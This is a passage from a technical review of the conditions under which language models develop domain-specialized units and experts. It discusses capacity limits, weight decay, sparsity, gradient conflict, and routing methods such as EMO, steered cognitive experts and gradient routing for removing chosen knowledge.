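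Skills also compete for a model's limited capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of invented biographies and web text, then tested whether they could recall facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 410 million weights recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30 percent or less of the training text, but about 80 percent of them when biographies made up 40 percent. Longer training barely helped. A model with 70 million weights learned almost none of the biographies at a 20 percent share, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

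Their explanation is that a full model devotes its next bit of storage to whatever reduces the average error most. If *r* is the share of biographies, learning them is worthwhile only when

*r* × (improvement on biographies) > (1 − *r*) × (improvement on web text)

When biographies make up 20 percent of the training data, a bit of the model's capacity is better used on biographies only if it helps at least four times as much there as on web text. At 40 percent, it has to help only 1.5 times as much. Larger models have already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so they start learning biographies at a smaller share. Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for calculating the slope of a line, so the competition for capacity affects skills as well as facts.

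These experiments measured what the models learned, not which units they used. The toy models suggest that rarely combined skills would share units when capacity is scarce, and most specialized skills in web text are rarely combined. Scarce capacity alone is therefore a weak explanation for why different domains would use separate units.

### A floor at zero and a price on weights

In Whittington and colleagues' simulations, variables separated only when activity could not fall below zero and training penalized both activity and weights. Most current language models lack the floor at zero. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used design for their feed-forward layers is SwiGLU, found in the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 families. Each SwiGLU unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, *u* and *g*, after passing *g* through a smooth function:

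activity = *u* × *g* / (1 + *e*⁻ᵍ)

When *g* is 2, the activity is 1.76 if *u* is 1 and −1.76 if *u* is −1. A unit that mixes two variables can therefore take negative values, so it doesn't need an offset that would increase its energy use. The function acts on each unit separately, so it may still favor aligning features with units, but Dorrell and colleagues' reason for separation no longer applies.

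Language models are usually trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For a single weight, this resembles an L2 penalty, which weakens connections without removing them. But when a signal passes through two weights in turn, weight decay can remove weak paths completely. If the task requires the product of weights *v* and *w* to be *c*, the smallest possible value of *v*² + *w*² is 2|*c*|, reached when the two weights are equal in size. A penalty on their squares therefore acts like an L1 penalty on their product.

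*Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning Rate* (2026) proves that weight decay can be essential for this kind of sparsity. Its proofs concern individual parameters multiplied together, whereas each unit in a language model has thousands of input and output weights. By the same reasoning, weight decay on such a unit penalizes the input weights as one group and the output weights as another. This can remove a weak unit, but it creates much less pressure to remove one task's connections from a unit that serves two tasks.

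Weight decay can also reduce superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy models to store 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions. The models kept only the most common features under strong weight decay, but stored many more, in overlapping directions, when decay was weak. The language models in the study showed strong superposition, so ordinary weight decay evidently does not prevent it.

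Experiments on weight decay in pretraining have measured effects other than functional specialization. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examines how well probes can read information from the model and how many dimensions its attention weights use. Neither measure shows whether different tasks depend on different units.

Connections are plentiful in a standard transformer. Weight decay leaves most weights small but nonzero, and every feed-forward unit adds its output to a shared stream that all later layers can read. Béna and Goodman found strong specialization only when modules had very few connections between them, and a standard transformer has no comparable bottleneck.

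### Sparse activity without an activity penalty

Language models develop fairly sparse activity even though the next-token error does not penalize activity. Because SwiGLU units are almost never exactly zero, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measures how much activity a model can do without. For each token, the researchers set the weakest activities in every feed-forward layer to zero and found the largest share they could remove while keeping 99 percent of the model's accuracy.

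| Model | Weights | Share of unit activities removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 50% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 66% |

Larger models generally tolerated more removal. Szatkowski and colleagues cite theoretical work that links sparse activity to flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes barely affect the error. If gradient descent favors flat minima, it could produce sparse activity without an explicit penalty.

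In models with a ReLU-like activation function, some activities are exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 93 percent of activities were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, which squares the output of a ReLU. Developers could also add a penalty on activity. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* found that a mild L1 penalty did not reduce performance at any model size tested.

Sparse activity on each token does not mean that different tasks use different units. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models in which Han and colleagues found specialization, tolerates the removal of 69 percent of its activities. It has about 1.77 million feed-forward units, so around 550,000 still contribute at each token, over 300 times as many as the top 0.1 percent they selected for each task. Two tasks could have quite different top units and still share most of the other contributing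 units.

Mixture-of-experts models impose a stricter limit. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of the 128 experts (6.25 percent) in a layer for each token. Szatkowski and colleagues found further sparsity within the experts. If half the activity in each chosen expert were unnecessary, a token would need about 3 percent of the layer's units. However, the router chooses experts separately for each token, and its choices need not follow the divisions between tasks.

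### Rich learning at scale

Flesch and colleagues found task-specific units in rich networks, whose features change during training, but not in lazy ones. Large models can be either, depending partly on how their starting weights and step sizes scale with layer width (their parameterization).

Suppose a network computes its answer by summing the outputs of a layer of *n* units, with readout weights of about 1. If it divides the sum by √*n*, each unit needs to change by only about 1/√*n* to change the answer by 1. If it divides by *n* instead, each unit needs to change by about 1.

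| Units in the layer | Change per unit, dividing by √*n* | Change per unit, dividing by *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

Under the √*n* rule, wider networks are lazier because each unit contributes little to the change. Dividing by *n* instead avoids this but requires larger training steps. Maximal update parameterization sets starting weights and step sizes so that features keep changing as networks grow wider, so size alone does not make a language model lazy.

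Measurements during pretraining suggest rich learning. *BitSparse* followed a model with 162 million weights whose units also use a squared ReLU. At the start, about half the activities were zero, as expected from random weights. The share then rose rapidly to 82 percent, which would not happen if the units kept their random features. Zhou and colleagues also found large changes in OLMoE's most important units during pretraining, which suggests that features keep developing.

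Mircea and colleagues found that, after an early phase, a linear approximation predicts the effect of a single training step almost perfectly. Many small steps can each be nearly linear and still add up to a large change in the features, so this result does not establish lazy learning.

Rich learning makes specialization possible without guaranteeing it, since in Saxe and colleagues' neural race it led to shared pathways.

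### The interference argument

If language models have neither a price on activity nor scarce connections, something else may separate their domains. Han and colleagues propose interference, in an argument with five steps:

1. Predicting varied text often takes several kinds of reasoning at once. Near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to narrow down the suspects, work out their motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through a window.
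2. The codes for these computations must stay separable, or they will corrupt one another while the model processes the text.
3. If the same units serve several computations, a weight update that improves one will tend to damage another.
4. Separate groups of units protect against both problems.
5. Nothing in training charges the model for activity, so saving energy cannot explain the separation. Interference may therefore be enough to cause it.

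As in the detective novel, one prediction can require several kinds of reasoning, but the strength of the pressure depends on how often this happens. Many tokens, such as those in the second half of a common phrase, can be predicted without reasoning about people or objects. Researchers could roughly estimate the frequency by counting the positions where ablating one domain's units harms the prediction and separately ablating another domain's units also harms it.

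The second step does not require separate units. In the rotated two-unit network, both units carry both variables, yet the variables remain perfectly separable. Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions, with some overlap between their directions. Liu and colleagues measured this overlap for the directions that represent tokens in the output layers of models from four families, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions.

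With 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is 1/64, so one fully active feature adds interference equal to about 1.6 percent activity in another. If 100 other features are active at once and their overlaps have random signs, the combined interference is typically about 16 percent. A wide model can therefore share dimensions among many features with little interference, as long as few are active together. In Liu and colleagues' toy models, stronger superposition reduced the error at a given width, so training can favor sharing.

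This objection is weaker for feed-forward units than for the output layer's directions. Units respond nonlinearly, and in the theoretical model of saturating neurons described earlier, strong activity in one task can weaken another even when their subspaces do not overlap. Using separate units for each task would prevent this interference.

### Whether domains' updates conflict

If the third step is right, gradients from different domains should often point in opposing directions. Researchers measure this with the cosine between two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.

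*PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tracked these cosines during pretraining. In a model with 750 million weights trained on six kinds of English text, the cosines were mostly positive. In a model with 1 billion weights trained on six languages, they seldom fell below −0.1, and related languages such as English and German aligned closely. In both models the cosines started high and declined. Training on one domain therefore usually helped the others or left them almost unchanged.

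*TFGN* (2026) reports average sizes close to zero for most pairs among prose, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and two programming languages. The exception is Python and JavaScript, at 0.42. These figures ignore the sign, so they show how strongly domains interact but not whether they help or harm each other. They also come from a network designed to learn new domains without forgetting old ones, which may have reduced the interaction.

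Individual tokens conflict much more. Mircea and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 472 million weights and measured how far improvements on some tokens were canceled by losses on others:

1 − |sum of changes in error| / (sum of the sizes of those changes)

The score is 0 when every token's error moves in the same direction and 1 when gains and losses cancel completely. Early in training, it rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.95, every 52.5 units of improvement on some tokens come with 47.5 units of damage on others, for a net gain of 5. Progress slowed sharply at the same time, and the cancellation affected larger models less.

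The two findings are compatible if most conflicts occur within domains. For example, one medical report continues "The patient was" with "admitted" and another with "discharged", and raising the probability of one word lowers that of the other. Separating medicine from law would not resolve this conflict. Averaging gradients over many medical texts cancels most such conflicts, and the average gradient may still agree with that of another domain.

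Two domains' gradients can also conflict at particular weights when their overall cosine is positive. Suppose the gradients for three weights are (3, −1, −1) in one domain and (3, 1, 1) in the other. The cosine is 7/11, or about 0.64, but the gradients have opposite signs for two of the three weights. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found substantial conflict of this kind between differently worded prompts. Domains might therefore conflict at the feed-forward units that later specialize, while attention weights and word embeddings keep the overall cosine positive.

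Little conflict late in training could mean that separation has already removed it, since gradients of tasks that use separate weights have a cosine of zero. The interference argument predicts conflict first and separation afterward. In the one experiment that tracked shared units closely from the start, Li and Li saw a clear dip in gradient alignment in only one of two runs, and it involved two grammar tasks in the same domain. The declining cosines in *PiKE* fit a gradual separation, but they also fit a model that first learns patterns common to all text, such as word frequencies, and then those particular to each domain.

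Interference between tokens is therefore well established, but the conflict measured so far between broad domains is weak on average. Neither *PiKE*'s kinds of text nor its languages correspond to Han and colleagues' four domains. A direct test would compare the gradients that language, formal, physical and social tasks produce on individual units, starting before those units specialize.

### Whether energy costs are needed

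Földiák and Young, whom Han and colleagues cite, attribute specialization in the brain to limits on energy. Firing uses a lot of energy, and giving each task its own neurons keeps most neurons quiet at any moment. Han and colleagues argue that such limits aren't necessary for specialization, because language models specialize without them.

Their argument holds against an explicit penalty on activity as a cause of specialization. It is weaker against sparse activity, because the models they studied may have developed it for other reasons. Removing two-thirds of Qwen2.5-32B's unit activities on each token does little damage. If having few active units promotes specialization, it could do so in both brains and language models, with sparsity arising from energy limits in brains and from the optimizer in language models. The argument also leaves out weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

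The two sides also explain different degrees of separation. The efficient-coding theorems describe units that each carry a single variable. Without the energy penalties and the floor at zero, units in one of Dorrell and colleagues' experiments mixed the two variables that the network had to report. Han and colleagues found a much looser division, in which a small share of units mattered mainly for one domain and the overlap grew as they counted more units. Finding a loose division without energy penalties is consistent with a theory in which those penalties produce a strict one.

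Even if language models can specialize without energy constraints, such constraints may still contribute to specialization in brains, because different causes can produce the same organization. A more direct test would compare the same network trained on the same text with and without a mild activity penalty. Han and colleagues' ablations could show whether the penalty sharpens the division between domains.

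### Conditions compared

| Condition | Evidence from pretraining | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks vary independently | Topic and format are nearly independent across web pages, but single passages can mix skills | Partly met |
| Skills occur in every combination | Likely for many pairs, with no direct count of skills | Unmeasured |
| Each task has its own outputs | One output layer scores every token | Unmet |
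| Capacity is scarce | About 0.002 bits of storage per training token in a 2024 model, and skills compete for space | Met |
| Connections are scarce | Most weights stay nonzero, and all layers use a shared stream | Unmet |
| Activity cannot fall below zero | SwiGLU units can be negative; some models use ReLU-like units | Unmet in most models |
| Training penalizes activity | The standard next-token error has no such term | Unmet |
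| Training penalizes weights | Weight decay is common | Met |
| Activity is sparse | Dense models tolerate losing 50 to 74 percent of unit activities, and mixtures of experts use few experts per token | Partly met |
| Learning is rich | Activity and the most important units change greatly during training | Met |
| Several kinds of reasoning occur at once | Examples exist, but no count of how often | Unmeasured |
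| Updates from different domains conflict | Tokens conflict strongly, but average gradients of domains rarely do | Partly met |

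## Experiments that change pretraining to produce specialized parts

To find out which of the conditions missing from ordinary pretraining matter, researchers can add one, keep the rest of training the same, and check whether specialization follows. Gao and colleagues made connections scarce by training transformers with few nonzero weights. Other researchers have added information about which text belongs together, using document boundaries, examples sorted by type of reasoning, or labels for particular subjects.

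### How an ordinary mixture of experts divides tokens

For each token, the router of a mixture of experts gives every expert a probability. The few experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities. To stop the router from relying on a handful of experts, training adds a load-balancing penalty:

*n* × sum over experts of (share of tokens sent to the expert × its average probability)

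Here *n* is the number of experts. If each token goes to one expert, the penalty is 1 when the tokens are spread evenly and *n* when the router assigns them all to the same expert with probability 1.

Developers often calculate this penalty over only a few documents at a time, which reduces communication between processors. If those documents are all medical articles, the penalty still pushes the router to use every expert, so it discourages reserving some experts for medicine. Dividing tokens among experts by word type avoids this conflict, because almost every document contains prepositions, names and verbs.

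*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by the experts that a standard mixture-of-experts model chose for them. The groups matched categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so the tokens of one document were scattered over many groups. The standard model appears to have been trained with expert use balanced over many documents, so balancing over only a few documents cannot fully explain the scattering. Another possible reason is that training does not reward the router for sending a document's tokens to the same experts.

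Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, used ablation to test experts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights. For each of three languages and three abilities, they disabled the 16 experts (of 128) most strongly associated with that language or ability. They called a set of experts modular if disabling it did more damage than disabling random sets, and if the largest effect on anything else was at most a third of the effect on the set's own domain. That limit corresponds to an ablation index of 0.5.

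Only the Arabic experts clearly passed. Disabling them cut the typical probability of the correct next token to about a sixth of its former value in Arabic text and about two-thirds in English. Arabic has its own script, so a router can recognize it from the tokens alone. Disabling the math experts lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on math problems and 11 on general questions. But these tests were small, and the 16-point drop in math was only four problems out of 25.

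The result may not hold for other mixture-of-experts models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Salomone and colleagues found that experts for different languages overlapped by 60 percent, while experts for languages and experts for tasks overlapped by 19 percent. Qwen3's developers balanced the use of experts across many documents, which may have contributed to the different result, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell.

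### One pool of experts per document

Wang and colleagues changed the routing rule in a model they call EMO. The router must select experts for all the tokens in a document from one shared pool, and different documents can have different pools. To form a pool, the router averages each expert's probability over the document's tokens and keeps the experts with the highest averages.

In this example, the document is "The patient coughed". The layer has four experts and a pool of two, and each token uses one expert. The numbers below are invented.

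| Token | A | B | C | D | Standard choice | EMO's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | D | B |
| patient | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | B | B |
| coughed | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | A | A |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | | |

Experts A and B have the highest averages, so they form the pool. In a standard mixture, "The" would go to D, which could receive that word from every document and come to specialize in articles. Under EMO's rule, "The" has to go to A or B, so an expert that handles medical words also learns to handle the ordinary words around them.

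The real model has 128 experts in each layer. Each token uses eight of them, one that is always active and seven that the router chooses from the other 127. For each document, the researchers drew the pool size at random between 8 and 127, because models trained with a fixed size performed worse with other sizes. They also balanced the use of experts over many documents, because balancing over fewer conflicted with having each document's tokens share a pool and made training unstable.

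The rule forces tokens in the same document to share experts. It does not require two medical documents to use the same experts, but they came to do so during training. EMO's tokens formed groups such as health, news reporting and US politics. Wang and colleagues also compared expert use across the 24 web topics defined by Wettig and colleagues. The similarity between topics was above 0.6 for most pairs in the standard mixture, but in EMO it was mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers.

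### Removing most of the experts

EMO and the standard model had the same design, with 14 billion weights, about 1 billion of them active for each token. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens, followed by a final phase of 50 billion tokens, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the routing rule. The table gives their scores with all experts available.

| Test | Standard mixture | EMO |
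|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe the two as matched, although EMO scored slightly lower on four of the five.

The researchers then used between about 100 and 1,400 questions from each subject to find the experts most relevant to it, removed the others, and tested the model on different questions. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO's accuracy on the exam questions fell by about 1 percentage point and the standard model's by about 10. With an eighth left, the drops were about 3 and 15 points.

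Two results count against the explanation that EMO simply learned to tolerate missing experts because it was trained with small pools. Accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing when the researchers kept random experts. Small sets chosen for a miscellaneous category of questions also did worse than small models trained from scratch, although sets chosen for specific subjects matched or beat such models.

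Keeping only a subject's experts tests whether they are sufficient for that subject. The researchers did not remove the math experts and test history, or the reverse, so they did not establish a double dissociation. The experts for two subjects could still overlap.

They also trained a standard mixture on the trillion tokens and applied the shared-pool rule only in the final phase, less than 5 percent of training. The table shows scores on MMLU, where guessing would score 25 percent.

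| Experts kept | Rule used throughout | Rule used only in the final phase |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

Applying the rule only late in training limited the drop to 3.5 points with 32 experts left, compared with about 10 for the standard mixture. Experts can therefore become much more self-sufficient at that stage, though applying the rule throughout training works better.

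### Steering experts toward chosen domains

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, chose the domains themselves and started from models that had already finished pretraining. They made four copies of every layer, including its attention, as experts for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router sends each token to one of the four. Training had three stages:

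1. **Experts.** The researchers collected 3,055 examples, and a language model assigned every sentence of the answers to one of the four domains. Each expert learned from the tokens in its own domain.
2. **Router.** They froze the experts and trained only the router on the same examples.
3. **Whole model.** They trained all the weights on 939,000 general instruction examples, without domain labels.

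The third stage used about 300 times as many examples as the first, yet the router continued to send each kind of text to the intended expert. In all five models, which had 135 million to 3 billion weights, early layers relied mainly on the language expert and later layers on the other three, an order the researchers had not imposed.

Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two math tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert harmed performance on almost every task. The ablations did not include a test devoted to social reasoning, so they cannot show whether social reasoning depends more on the social expert than on the logic expert, as a double dissociation would require.

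To measure the effect on reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained two other models on the same data. One was the original, undivided model, and the other had four copies of each layer that were not steered toward domains.

| Starting model | Test | Undivided | Four experts, no steering | Four experts, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | GSM8K | 36.8% | 30.5% | 34.7% |
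| | MMLU | 29.7% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | GSM8K | 58.0% | 51.6% | 57.2% |
| | MMLU | 48.6% | 45.2% | 45.4% |

Dividing the model without steering reduced accuracy on both tests, and steering recovered most of the loss in three of the four comparisons. The steered model was more accurate than the undivided one in only one comparison, so specialization mainly offset the accuracy lost by dividing the model.

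When the experts shared attention layers, as they do in most mixtures of experts, the same training produced specialization in a model with 1 billion weights but not in models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion. Even training examples labeled with the intended division may not produce it if the architecture is unsuitable.

### Choosing which weights each example can change

Gradient routing controls the division more directly. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024), which describes multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. For a single weight, the simplest version changes the usual update to

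change in *w* = −η × *m* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

where *m* is 1 if that kind of example may change the weight and 0 if it may not. A developer can use this to collect dangerous knowledge in a few units and delete them after training.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small group of units in each layer for the knowledge they wanted to remove. The label on each training example determined which weights that example could change.

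| Label | Reserved units | Other units |
|---|---|---|
| Target knowledge | Active and updated | Active but not updated |
| Other knowledge | Switched off | Active and updated |
| No label | Active and updated | Active and updated |

Switching off the reserved units for some of the other text trains the rest of the model to work without them.

Researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units and one of 32 attention heads in each layer for Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled, so it could update any unit. After they deleted the reserved units, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is less than 1 percent of the unlabeled Spanish tokens, a measure of how much had leaked into the rest of the model.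 Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish text unlabeled, and it was lower in larger models across the sizes tested, from 8 million to 64 million weights.

The unlabeled text probably leaked so little because the labeled text had given the reserved units a head start. In a model trained with complete labels, new Spanish text produced relatively larger gradients in the reserved units than in the others, even without a mask. Brokman and Gilboa attributed branch specialization to a similar head start.

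Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general performance, the model performed worse on biology than models trained on text without the biology articles. Reaching that level took about 5 percent more computation with this method. Relearning biology took 350 training steps, as many as for a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. It took only 50 steps for a model that had learned biology before a standard unlearning method suppressed it. Knowledge left outside the reserved units should have made relearning faster, so most of the biology knowledge had been in those units.

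*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several subjects and to models with up to 5 billion weights. Each subject has its own small module beside the main feed-forward layers, and labels determine which module learns from each example. Switching off different modules let one model approximate several models, each trained without a different category of data. When a subject's text also updated the main layers, the model performed better on that subject, but its knowledge of the subject was harder to remove. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient routing after pretraining, to models with up to 32 billion weights.

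### What the added signals imply about ordinary pretraining

| Method | Added signal | Who chooses the categories |
|---|---|---|
| EMO | Document boundaries | No one; they emerge in training |
| Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners | 3,055 examples sorted by domain | Researchers |
| Gradient routing | Subject labels on part of the text | Researchers |

EMO is the closest of the three methods to ordinary pretraining, because web text already comes in documents. Its success shows that the text contains enough information to form subject-related groups of experts, and that a standard router does not fully use this information. The other two methods show that networks can maintain a division chosen by people, but provide less evidence about which division would form if people did not choose it.

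The drawbacks were small in most of these experiments. EMO's scores fell slightly, and gradient routing needed a little more computation. Many arrangements of units may therefore predict text almost equally well, and if so, a modest signal could determine which one training produces. The steered experts fit this explanation, because long training without labels did not undo their division. But that training was fine-tuning with a low learning rate, and a full pretraining run might have changed them more.

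Other causes may also produce specialization, so these experiments don't show that the added signal is necessary. Han and colleagues found domain-selective units in ordinary dense models, which had no expert pools or gradient masks.

EMO's standard counterpart may have such units too. Zhou and colleagues found that different kinds of text relied on different units in OLMoE, a mixture with a similar design. If a standard mixture's math units are scattered across all 128 experts, keeping only 32 experts would remove most of those units and ruin its math performance, even if each unit were highly specialized. EMO may therefore have gathered specialized units into the same experts, made individual units more specialized, or both. Wang and colleagues released both models, so researchers could tell these possibilities apart by ablating individual units in each.
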